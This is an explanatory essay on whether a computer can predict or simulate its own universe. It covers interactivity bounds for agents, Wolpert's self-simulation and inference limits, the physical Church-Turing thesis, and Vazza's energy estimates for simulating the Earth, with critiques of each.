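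Predicting further ahead makes the mismatch worse. If an agent fills a square of $100 \times 100$ cells in the Game of Life, its state 1,000 steps from now can depend on a square of $2{,}100 \times 2{,}100$ cells, 441 times as many as it occupies. Over a long enough period, the relevant part of the environment becomes too large for any fixed memory to hold.

Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $b_{\text{future}}$ what it will observe and do over a chosen number of steps. Then

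$$\text{interactivity} = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

where the first term is the description length of the future on its own and the second is its description length for someone who already has the past. An agent that turns left forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in describing its future. A high score requires a future that is complex but predictable from the past.

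Their main theorem concerns an agent's capacity $C$, which depends on the size of its internal state. For some fraction $\alpha$ below one, and up to constants that don't depend on the agent,

$$\alpha C \le \text{highest possible interactivity} \le C.$$

The lower bound comes from a very slow agent that stores its history in part of its memory and uses the rest to run a smaller agent, trying that agent's possible futures one by one. Any finite agent could therefore score higher with more capacity.

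The upper bound needs a qualification, because its proof assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, while the definition also counts observations as behaviour. An agent with almost no memory would score highly in an environment that displayed the same million random bits twice, because the first display makes the second predictable. The bound is more likely to hold for an agent that observes only its own actions.

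In a second theorem, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Here they replace description length, which is uncomputable, with prediction error. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's error minus the learner's. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The result therefore follows largely from the choice of goal, and it doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, must learn forever.

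Their experiment used an agent that observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. At every step, a policy network planned ten actions that the frozen predictor would get wrong and the learning predictor would get right. The policy was either a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, or a ReLU network, which also sets negative values to zero between layers. ReLU networks can represent far more functions, because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

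The linear network nevertheless did better. Its actions settled into slowly changing waves that a learner could follow, and its score stayed high. The ReLU network's actions lost all predictable structure, and its score collapsed. Adding layers to the linear network helped a lot, while widening it helped only a little. Lewandowski and colleagues used at most four layers, and they acknowledge that unstable training may explain part of the difference. The experiment tests continual learning methods and has no external environment, so it provides no evidence about how large the real world is compared with real agents.

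### How a computer can simulate its own universe

A computer can, under certain assumptions, simulate the whole universe it belongs to, which is surprising given the counting argument. Wolpert (2024) proves this in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* for a universe made up of a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states. The computer's memory is finite at every moment, but it can grow by any finite amount, any number of times. Time moves in steps, the universe is deterministic, and a program can calculate the universe's later states from its starting state. The computer can run any program and has unlimited time.

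The difficulty is that the computer's program affects the future it is supposed to calculate. Wolpert deals with this using the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It implies that a program can contain and use a complete description of itself. Ordinary English allows a similar trick:

*Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

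Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction. The phrase appears once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy, so there is no endless regress.

Let $g(t, w, n)$ be the state of the universe at time $t$ if the surroundings start in state $w$ and the computer starts with program $n$. Wolpert shows that for every $t$ there is a program $n^*$ such that

$$\text{output of } n^* \text{ on input } w = g(t, w, n^*)$$

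for every starting state $w$. The output includes the computer's own state at time $t$.

In one of Wolpert's examples of how this can work, the computer first stores an exact record of its surroundings. It then cuts itself off from them and only counts steps until noon. After noon it leaves its old memory untouched and adds new memory, where it calculates what the surroundings were like at noon. The old memory is an exact record of the computer at noon, and the new memory describes everything else. Wolpert admits that this is mild cheating, since the computer doesn't simulate anything until the moment has passed. He also gives a version that calculates a series of past states one after another.

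Wolpert also proves that the computer can never finish by noon. If it did, its memory at noon would contain a description of itself plus a description of the surroundings, so it would have to be longer than itself. For example, if the surroundings take 1,000 bits to describe and the computer is using 5,000 bits of memory at noon, describing the whole universe at noon takes 6,000 bits, which don't fit. The computer can store them later, once its memory has grown, but by then the universe takes at least 7,000 bits to describe.

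This is consistent with the counting argument, which rules out a complete record of the present in a finite memory. Wolpert's computer produces a complete record of the past in a memory that has since grown. If the memory couldn't grow, a literal record of the computer and its surroundings would never fit.

A real computer would have to build its extra memory from surrounding matter, which would eventually run out in a finite world. It would also need a perfect reading of everything outside it at the start. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets the assumptions. He uses "universe" to include a limited region or a simplified description of one. Whether a program can calculate real physics is a separate question. Wolpert also proves that no general method can identify which universes can simulate themselves.

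A complete forecast of noon can't help an agent decide what to do at noon if it arrives after noon. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) describes a similar delay. Deciding whether an arbitrary program stops within $T$ steps can take at least $T + 1$ steps, because in the worst case the only method is to run the program and then report the answer. The delay doesn't apply to every program. If a program prints "this program stops within ten steps" and then stops, the statement is true. An agent can likewise predict parts of its world well in advance. Astronomers can calculate eclipses decades ahead because they can ignore nearly everything else, including their own computers.

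### Questions a device can't answer about itself

Some predictions fail even with unlimited memory and time. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object would see the future as plainly as the past. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that this is wrong in a limited sense, even if the universe is neither quantum nor chaotic.

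Wolpert studied inference devices, which include anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Someone sets up the device with a question, and the device gives an answer. Suppose the question is "Will your answer be no?" and the device must reply yes or no. Yes is wrong because the answer wasn't no, and no is wrong because the answer was no. The device would fail even with a faster processor or a better theory of physics.

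*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result by asking a device whether the universe will be in a certain set of states at noon, where the set depends on the device's answer. The limit holds even in a universe with finitely many states and for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. It doesn't conflict with self-simulation, since a computer that answered wrongly at noon can work out afterwards that it was wrong.

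Similar questions arise whenever a forecast affects what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road, where the builders see the map and then build the road somewhere else. But if the builders prefer to follow the map, almost any route drawn on it will turn out correct.

Another device may be able to answer the question that the first can't. But Wolpert proved that if two devices can have any combination of settings, they can't both reliably infer each other's answers. If two forecasting centres met this condition, at least one would face some question about the other's forecast that it couldn't be sure of answering correctly.

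## Could a computer run the laws of physics at all?

Wolpert's self-simulation theorem assumes that a program can calculate the universe's later states from its starting state. This assumption could be false even for a computer with unlimited memory and time. If the behaviour of matter depended on the answers to undecidable questions, such as whether any given program will ever stop, no computer could run the laws of physics.

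### The physical Church-Turing thesis

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently worked out what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and time. Turing imagined a simple device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The review article *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the thesis was originally a claim about human calculation, not about nature.

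The physical Church-Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute (as stated in Arrighi and Dowek, 2011, *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*). If this is true, new kinds of hardware may be faster than today's computers, but they will never solve a problem that today's computers couldn't solve with enough memory and time.

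Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that people could experiment on. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the system. If the system behaves randomly, the computer has to produce each result with the same probability as the system does.

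A Turing machine can't meet this standard for classical physics, because a pendulum's angle can take any value in a continuous range, and no finite input can specify most of those values exactly. Deutsch instead described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A common weaker standard requires only that a Turing machine can simulate any finite system to any desired accuracy. A chaotic system may need many extra digits, but the number is still finite for a fixed period and accuracy.

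Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* distinguishes modest, bold and super-bold forms of the thesis. The modest form covers only physical systems that compute, while the bold form covers the behaviour of all physical systems. The super-bold form adds that a program can answer every question about that behaviour, such as whether a system will ever settle down. A universe governed by the rules of the Game of Life would fit the bold form but not the super-bold one, because some questions about its distant future are undecidable. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis*, nobody knows whether any of the three forms is true of our universe.

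### What would refute it

A physical process that computed something no Turing machine can compute would refute the thesis. Deutsch imagines a theory predicting that a certain device can report, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever stop. People could test the device by running programs on an ordinary computer. If the device reported that a program would never stop, and the program stopped a year later, the theory would be wrong. But no run, however long, could confirm that a program never stops. Deutsch thinks people could still have good reason to trust the device, since they trust pocket calculators because they believe the physical theory behind the design rather than because they have checked every answer.

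Quantum theory in its most general form doesn't forbid a device like this. Arrighi and Dowek discuss an example from the physicist Michael Nielsen. Let $h(i)$ be 1 if program number $i$ eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, and consider the operation

$$|i, b\rangle \rightarrow |i,\; b \oplus h(i)\rangle,$$

which flips the bit $b$ exactly when program $i$ stops. Anyone who could carry it out would set $b$ to 0, apply the operation and read off the answer. The general rules of quantum theory require only that an operation be unitary, meaning roughly that it is reversible and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. This operation is unitary, but nobody has any idea how to build it.

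In some solutions to Einstein's equations for gravity, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, an observer could receive the result of an endless computation after a finite time. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) mention rotating black holes as a possible example in *The Search for Technosignatures*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is sceptical of such proposals. He writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* (2017) that many such devices would need so much energy in so small a space that they would collapse into black holes.

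Aaronson also reports an argument that the physicist Roger Penrose likes to cite. Some proposals for a quantum theory of gravity add up contributions from every possible four-dimensional shape, and no program can always tell whether two such shapes are equivalent. Mateus Araújo replied in the comments that this makes only one method of calculation uncomputable. Another method might give the same predictions without having to determine whether shapes are equivalent.

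### Physical conditions that guarantee computability

The logician Robin Gandy derived the physical thesis from more basic assumptions about the world. In Arrighi and Dowek's account, there are five:

- The laws are the same everywhere.
- The laws are the same at all times.
- A finite region can be in only finitely many states.
- Information travels at a limited speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is blank, and blank space stays blank unless something reaches it.

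The proof divides space into equal cubes and time into equal steps. Each cube has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on the cubes near it, so a finite table can list every case. Because the laws don't vary, the same table works for every cube at every step. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends on nine cells with two states each, so the table has $2^9 = 512$ rows. A computer can apply the table to all the cubes that aren't blank at each step.

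Arrighi and Dowek show that the proof needs all five assumptions. For instance, if the laws could differ from place to place, cube number $i$ could flip its contents if and only if program $i$ stops, and an experimenter could find out whether a program stops by checking its cube.

The assumption of finitely many states conflicts with current quantum theory. Even a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a continuous range of states, and the digits of a number describing its state could list which programs stop. Arrighi and Dowek instead assume that measuring a finite region can have only finitely many outcomes. They also restrict which numbers can describe a state, and then prove a quantum version of Gandy's theorem. The restriction on numbers is harder to justify physically, and they accept that it has consequences for theories with continuous space and time.

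The theorem replaces a vague question with several that physicists can investigate, though it doesn't prove that our universe is computable. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out that the theorem's assumptions can be falsified once someone gives explicit limits. A single signal faster than the speed limit would refute one of them, whereas refuting the thesis itself would require ruling out every possible program.

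### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that the universe can't be a simulation, for reasons of logic. Their argument has five steps:

1. A final theory of physics would be a formal system, made up of axioms that a computer could list and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Space and time would be among those consequences.
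2. The system would be consistent and able to express arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable, including the statement that it is consistent. Results by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin set further limits.
3. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete account of nature therefore needs a "truth predicate" from outside the system, which certifies these truths without any algorithm. Nature itself contains something that corresponds to it.
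5. Every simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave this part of nature out.

The first step is a reasonable picture of what many physicists hope for. Gödel's theorems apply to such a system, but Faizal and colleagues misstate Chaitin's result. Chaitin's theorem covers only statements that a particular string has a description length above a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues write that a system can't decide any statement whose own description length is above the limit. But if $x$ is a random string of a billion bits, the statement "$x = x$" has an enormous description length and a one-line proof.

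The argument fails at the third and fourth steps. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a formal system can prove with what a computer can run. In the Game of Life, for example, there may be no proof that a certain grid will never settle down, but a computer can still apply the rules and produce the next grid. If the grid never settles down, the simulation won't either, whether or not anyone can prove it.

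Gödel's second theorem provides an even simpler example. Most mathematicians work within a set of axioms called ZFC. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) explains that a broad class of consistent theories, including ZFC if it is consistent, can't prove their own consistency. Suppose a program goes through every possible proof from these axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program will run forever and ZFC can't prove that it will, but any laptop can still run it.

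To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to identify a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and they don't. They mention black-hole microstates but don't prove that any particular microstate is uncomputable. The truth predicate is non-algorithmic by definition, so claiming that nature contains it assumes most of what they set out to prove.

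As evidence, they point to undecidable questions that physicists have found. One concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy and the next lowest. No program can determine for every possible model of a material whether the gap persists as the material becomes infinitely large. But for any finite piece of such a model, a program can calculate the energies to any desired accuracy. Results like this count against the super-bold thesis, at least for idealised infinite materials, but not against the bold thesis, and a simulation only requires the bold thesis to be true.

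Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can prove. But a mathematician can be sure that a system's unprovable Gödel statement is true only by being sure that the system is consistent, and a program given the same assumption can draw the same conclusion. Khan's *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026) defends their paper and suggests that non-algorithmic understanding is part of nature itself and resembles consciousness. Khan, who has written earlier papers with Faizal, gives no example of a physical process that depends on such understanding.

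Redden's reply also has a weak point. He cites the Church-Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that a device more powerful than a Turing machine is physically possible. But the physical version of the thesis is the claim that no such device is possible, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The better reason to doubt that such devices are possible is that nobody has found one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also stress that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Their own objection to simulating a complex system such as a brain is that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles that constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if these were known. This limit on measurement and modelling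 would remain even if the physical thesis were true.

### The cost on an ordinary computer

A computable problem can still take far longer than the age of the universe to solve. The extended Church-Turing thesis, a stronger claim about efficiency, holds that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can simulate any reasonable kind of computer with at most a polynomial increase in time. *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers as a possible counterexample, since it is much faster than any known method for ordinary computers.

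A row of tiny magnets, called spins, shows why quantum systems are hard to simulate. Each spin points up or down when measured, so three spins have eight possible arrangements. Before the measurement, their quantum state contains a separate number, called an amplitude, for each arrangement. In general, $N$ spins need $2^N$ amplitudes. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 spins take up 17 gigabytes and 50 spins take up 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred spins have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

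Table salt has the same problem. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total. Suppose a program divides the space around the atoms into a coarse grid of 1,000 points, ten in each direction. Each electron can be at any point, so there are $1{,}000^{28} = 10^{84}$ arrangements. Electrons are identical, and swapping two of them changes only the sign of the amplitude, so the program can store one amplitude for each set of 28 occupied points. If it ignores the electrons' spin, that leaves about $2 \times 10^{54}$ amplitudes, which is still more than 10,000 for every atom in the Earth.

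Adding up the system's possible histories one at a time saves memory, as it does in a POMDP, but still takes exponential time. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, Lloyd (2013) acknowledges that someone might find a way to compress the problem for quantum systems in general, but says that none is known. Proving that no efficient method exists would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which theorists have long tried to do.

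Physicists routinely simulate salt without computing its exact quantum state, which many questions about salt don't require. The most popular method, density functional theory, works mainly with the average density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid. The method has to approximate how the electrons affect one another, and its simplest version can be wrong by a factor of two about a semiconductor's band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have.

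Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin studied quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate a system's properties by random sampling. These methods become very slow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and Ringel and Kovrizhin found that, for some systems, no local reformulation can remove the negative contributions. News reports in 2017 presented their paper as proof that the universe isn't a simulation. Vidal and colleagues summarise it as showing that simulating a certain quantum Hall effect, which occurs in thin materials in strong magnetic fields, would be exponentially difficult. The result is narrower than either description, because it leaves open whether other classical methods could do better. Even a proof that they couldn't would show only that the simulation needs a great deal of computation on a classical computer, and it wouldn't apply to a quantum one.

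### What a quantum computer changes

In 1982, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested using one quantum system to simulate another. A quantum computer doesn't have to store $2^{300}$ amplitudes as separate numbers, because the state of 300 qubits already has that many amplitudes. In 1996, Lloyd published a general method for systems in which each part interacts with only a few others. The computer divides time into short steps and in each one applies a small operation to every group of interacting parts. A chain of 300 spins in which only neighbours interact has 299 pairs, so 1,000 steps take about 300,000 operations.

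A measurement at the end gives one arrangement of the spins, not the whole list of amplitudes, so the computer has to repeat the run to estimate averages. Finding a material's lowest-energy state, which chemists often want, can be much harder than simulating how the material changes from a known state. In the worst cases, finding that lowest-energy state probably takes exponential time even on a quantum computer.

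Quantum computers don't extend what is computable. Deutsch proved that his universal quantum computer can compute the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. Arrighi and Dowek note that a person could simulate a quantum computer, very slowly, by multiplying matrices with pen and paper.

Lloyd argues that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the standard model, the current theory of elementary particles, and any theory of quantum gravity with local interactions. The simulation must ignore detail below some smallest distance. Aaronson was more cautious, writing that by 2017 Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill had given efficient quantum methods for some simple field theories, but not yet for gauge theories, the kind the standard model uses.

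### A universe with finitely many qubits

Field theories seem to need infinitely many qubits even for a small region, because the field can vary over ever smaller distances. Aaronson argues that gravity removes this problem. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, and Aaronson puts the limit at about $10^{69}$ qubits per square metre of the region's surface. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it does now, galaxies more than about 20 billion light years away are receding faster than light. A sphere of that radius has a surface of $4.5 \times 10^{53}$ square metres, which gives a few times $10^{122}$ qubits, a figure Aaronson rounds to $10^{122}$.

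A quantum computer with that many qubits could simulate the observable universe. A classical computer could also do it, to high precision, in about $2^{10^{122}}$ steps, a number with about $3 \times 10^{121}$ digits. Aaronson considers the number of qubits an upper limit, possibly a very loose one. He argues that anyone who thinks even this simulation is impossible in principle has to reject the Church-Turing thesis and explain how nature computes something uncomputable.

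Aaronson's argument depends on ideas about quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whose criticism of the simulation hypothesis prompted his post, replied that she was claiming nobody yet knows how to do such a simulation, not that it was impossible. She said people who claim we live in a simulation should first solve that problem.

Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, observed that a finite universe would make the physical Church-Turing thesis almost trivial. If a system has finitely many states, a big enough table can list what follows each one, and a Turing machine can look up the answer. The more interesting question is whether a short program can replace the table. The known laws of physics suggest that it can, since they are short enough to fit on a T-shirt, as Lloyd remarks.

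Aaronson was discussing simulators outside our universe, who could choose its starting state and wouldn't have to measure it first, as Wolpert's computer does.

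## What would it cost to simulate the universe, or only the Earth?

Anyone running a simulation in a universe like ours would have to build a computer out of matter and run it on a finite supply of energy. Even if a program can calculate everything that physical systems do, the laws of physics limit how much a computer can store, how fast it can work and how little heat it can give off. Researchers have used these limits to estimate the resources needed to simulate the universe, the Earth, or only the experiences of the people on it. Their estimates for the Earth differ by more than fifty powers of ten, mainly because the researchers disagree about what a simulation has to contain.

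### Limits on memory, speed and heat

The Bekenstein bound on information, which Aaronson applied to the observable universe, depends on a region's size and energy. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$, including the energy locked up in its mass, can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Only black holes reach the bound, and for them it works out at Aaronson's figure of about $10^{69}$ bits per square metre.

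Energy also limits a computer's speed. A quantum system with average energy $E$ takes at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a clearly distinguishable state, so a computer with that energy can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd used this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second if it could use all its mass as energy. Splitting the work among many processors wouldn't raise the total, because each would get less energy and run more slowly.

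This computer could store at most about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits in a litre, and to do so it would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. A cooler design with one bit on each atomic nucleus would store about $10^{25}$ bits and perform about $10^{40}$ operations per second.

Erasing information produces heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one random bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so wiping a gigabyte takes at least $2 \times 10^{-11}$ joules. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, the minimum is about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per bit. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains that the principle applies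 beyond deleting files, to any step in which two different states of a computer lead to the same next state, because the computer then loses the information about which state it was in before.

### What the universe could have computed

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the limits on speed and memory to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. The matter in that region has an energy of roughly $10^{68}$ joules, which allows about $10^{102}$ operations per second. Over ten billion years, or $3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, that comes to about $10^{120}$ operations.

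Lloyd also calculated that the same matter could store about $10^{90}$ bits if all of it turned into radiation. Including gravity raises the figure to about $10^{120}$ bits, although he warns that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. For comparison, his deliberately high estimate for all human-made computers was about $10^{31}$ operations in the two years up to 2001.

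Lloyd's figures are both an upper limit on what a computer made of all the matter in the universe could have done so far and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately from the beginning. A computer that used everything in a universe like ours could therefore simulate such a universe no faster than it unfolds.

### Vazza's three simulations

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) asked whether anyone in a universe with our physics could simulate ours. He calculated the largest number of bits that a region could hold under the Bekenstein bound, then multiplied it by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit at 2.7 kelvin. He took the result as the energy needed to encode the region's state.

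Vazza starts with the visible universe, a sphere with a radius of about 47 billion light years. It could hold $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ bits, and encoding them would take $8.9 \times 10^{101}$ joules. All the mass and energy in the sphere comes to only $2.7 \times 10^{71}$ joules, so he concludes that nobody could simulate the visible universe down to the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, where current theories of physics stop working. The number of bits is probably too high, because the bound assumes weak gravity and Aaronson's limit per square metre gives about a tenth as many for a sphere of this size. The conclusion still holds, since encoding a tenth as many bits would take far more energy than the sphere contains.

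The Earth alone, still at full resolution, could hold $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ bits. Encoding them would take $2.6 \times 10^{52}$ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of about 140,000 Suns into energy. Vazza estimates that every time step would then take roughly the same amount again. By his figures, about nine million steps would use up the whole mass of the Milky Way. If each step lasted the Planck time, $5.4 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, those steps would cover less than $10^{-36}$ seconds of the Earth's history.

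No experiment comes close to measuring the Planck length, so a simulator could use a coarser resolution without contradicting any data. Vazza looks for the smallest scale that experiments have probed throughout the planet. Particle colliders probe very small distances, but only in a few tunnels. Cosmic rays have even higher energies, but they probe only the hundred kilometres or so of air above the ground. Neutrinos can pass through the entire Earth, and the most energetic one he considers carried about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. Its wavelength was $1.2 \times 10^{-23}$ metres, about a hundred million times smaller than a proton.

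Vazza multiplies the information in the full-resolution Earth by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to a neutrino's wavelength. This leaves $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ bits, which would take $4.3 \times 10^{28}$ joules to encode, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. He accepts that a fairly advanced civilisation might manage that.

The difficulty with this version is speed. Following Lloyd, Vazza assumes that the simulators use a black hole, the fastest computer per bit that known physics might allow. A black hole that could store the data would have a radius of about 1.3 nanometres and a mass of $9 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms. It could perform $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations per bit per second at its own temperature, or $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ at the ten million degrees that infalling matter might reach.

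To follow the neutrino, the simulation has to move forward in steps of $4.1 \times 10^{-32}$ seconds, the time light takes to cross one wavelength. A simulated second therefore contains about $2.4 \times 10^{31}$ steps. At one operation per bit per step, the black hole would need about 100 million years for each simulated second, or 1.3 million years in the hotter case. (The paper prints 14 million years for the hotter case, but its own figure of $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ seconds is about 1.3 million.)

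Vazza estimates that running this simulation in real time would take at least $10^{66}$ watts, enough to use up all the mass and energy in the visible universe in about three days. Multiplying his figures together gives about a twentieth of that power, so the mass and energy would run out in about two months.

| Simulation | Information | Energy to encode it | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
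| Visible universe, full resolution | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ bits | $8.9 \times 10^{101}$ joules | None, as the energy to start doesn't exist |
| Earth, full resolution | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ bits | $2.6 \times 10^{52}$ joules | Over $10^{31}$ years |
| Earth, neutrino resolution | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ bits | $4.3 \times 10^{28}$ joules | 1.3 million to 100 million years |

Vazza doesn't give a running time for simulating the Earth at full resolution, because he has already ruled that out as needing too much energy. The time in the table comes from applying his black-hole method at the black hole's own temperature, with steps of one Planck time.

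These results apply only to simulators whose physics matches ours. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with random values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a computer could simulate the Earth at neutrino resolution in real time on roughly the equivalent of a nuclear reactor's output, but those universes' constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude.

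### Does every stored bit cost energy?

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but Vazza applies that minimum to storing one. Bennett points out that copying data onto blank memory erases nothing, because subtracting the original from the copy makes the memory blank again.

It is still defensible to count the energy needed to clear the simulator's memory before it starts. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* counts bits that a computation receives irreversibly, apart from its input, the same way as bits it erases. But a simulator has to clear its memory only once, whereas Vazza counts this energy for the full-resolution Earth's entire memory at every step.

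The rules a simulation follows partly determine whether it has to erase information as it runs. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell dies, so a grid with one live cell and an empty grid both lead to an empty grid. A computer that keeps only the latest grid therefore loses the information about which grid came before. As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of physics never merge two states this way, so a computer simulating them could in principle replace each state with the next without erasing anything.

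Ordinary computers erase information because they use operations such as AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

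Bennett showed that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps like this one, as long as the program keeps a copy of its input. These steps leave behind extra bits that gradually fill the memory, but the program can clear them by copying its result and then running backwards.

Vazza says in a footnote on reversible computing that AND and error correction make some erasure unavoidable. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without erasing anything, but he is right about error correction. A computer that corrects a mistake has to erase the information about what went wrong, and Lloyd agrees that any real computer would give off heat for this reason.

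Even a reversible computer would need energy to correct its errors. Simulating the Earth at neutrino resolution takes about $4 \times 10^{82}$ operations per simulated second. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors at 2.7 kelvin would take about $10^{50}$ joules for each simulated second, the energy in the mass of nearly 600 Suns. Reversible computing would have reduced the energy needed for erasure ten-billion-fold, but the simulation would still be far out of reach. A lower error rate would reduce the energy further, but nobody knows how low the rate could go in such a machine.

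The choice of 2.7 degrees is also open to question. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) pointed out that the disorder from erasing bits can go into any system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, so it doesn't have to go into the background radiation. They were replying to the idea that alien civilisations might be sleeping until the universe is colder, when a joule of energy could erase up to $10^{30}$ times as many bits.

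For example, heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive a machine that erases bits and pushes their disorder into the cold body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far the bodies are from their most disordered state, whatever the temperature of space. Bennett and colleagues don't discuss Vazza, but their argument means that the background radiation doesn't fix the energy needed per bit, as he assumes. The simulators would still need enough order to use up.

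### How many bits does the Earth contain?

The Bekenstein bound gives the most information a region could hold, which can be far more than is needed to describe what the region actually contains. Under Vazza's method, encoding a grain of sand one millimetre across would take about $5 \times 10^{11}$ joules, nearly four times the energy in the grain's mass. If one bit for each atomic nucleus were enough, encoding the grain would take less than a thousandth of a joule.

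Lloyd's figure of $10^{25}$ nuclei per kilogram gives about $10^{50}$ nuclei for the whole Earth. Ten or twenty bits per nucleus is a reasonable guess for describing where the atoms are and how they move, which gives a total of about $10^{51}$ bits. That is about $10^{24}$ times less than Vazza's full-resolution figure.

It is also close to his figure for the neutrino-resolution Earth, but this seems to be a coincidence. The Bekenstein bound doesn't contain the Planck length, so it gives no reason to scale the answer by the area of a neutrino's wavelength. An ordinary three-dimensional grid with cells of that size would need about $6 \times 10^{89}$ cells to cover the Earth.

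Vazza considers whether he has overestimated the information needed. He found in earlier work that roughly $10^{17}$ bits can describe the statistical evolution of the cosmic web, the network of matter that connects galaxies. But he thinks an error-free simulation at every scale would need vastly more, and doubts that anyone could reduce his totals by several orders of magnitude. His view is reasonable if the simulation has to reproduce anything that could happen down to the Planck length, but a simulation of the Earth's atoms would need far less information.

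Vazza's claim that the visible universe is too big to store also depends heavily on including everything down to the Planck length. By Lloyd's formula for black holes, his $10^{90}$ bits for matter would fit in a black hole with the mass of about 2.6 million Suns, lighter than the one at the centre of the Milky Way. The $10^{90}$ figure leaves out gravity, including the information in black holes themselves, and nobody knows whether a black hole could work as a computer.

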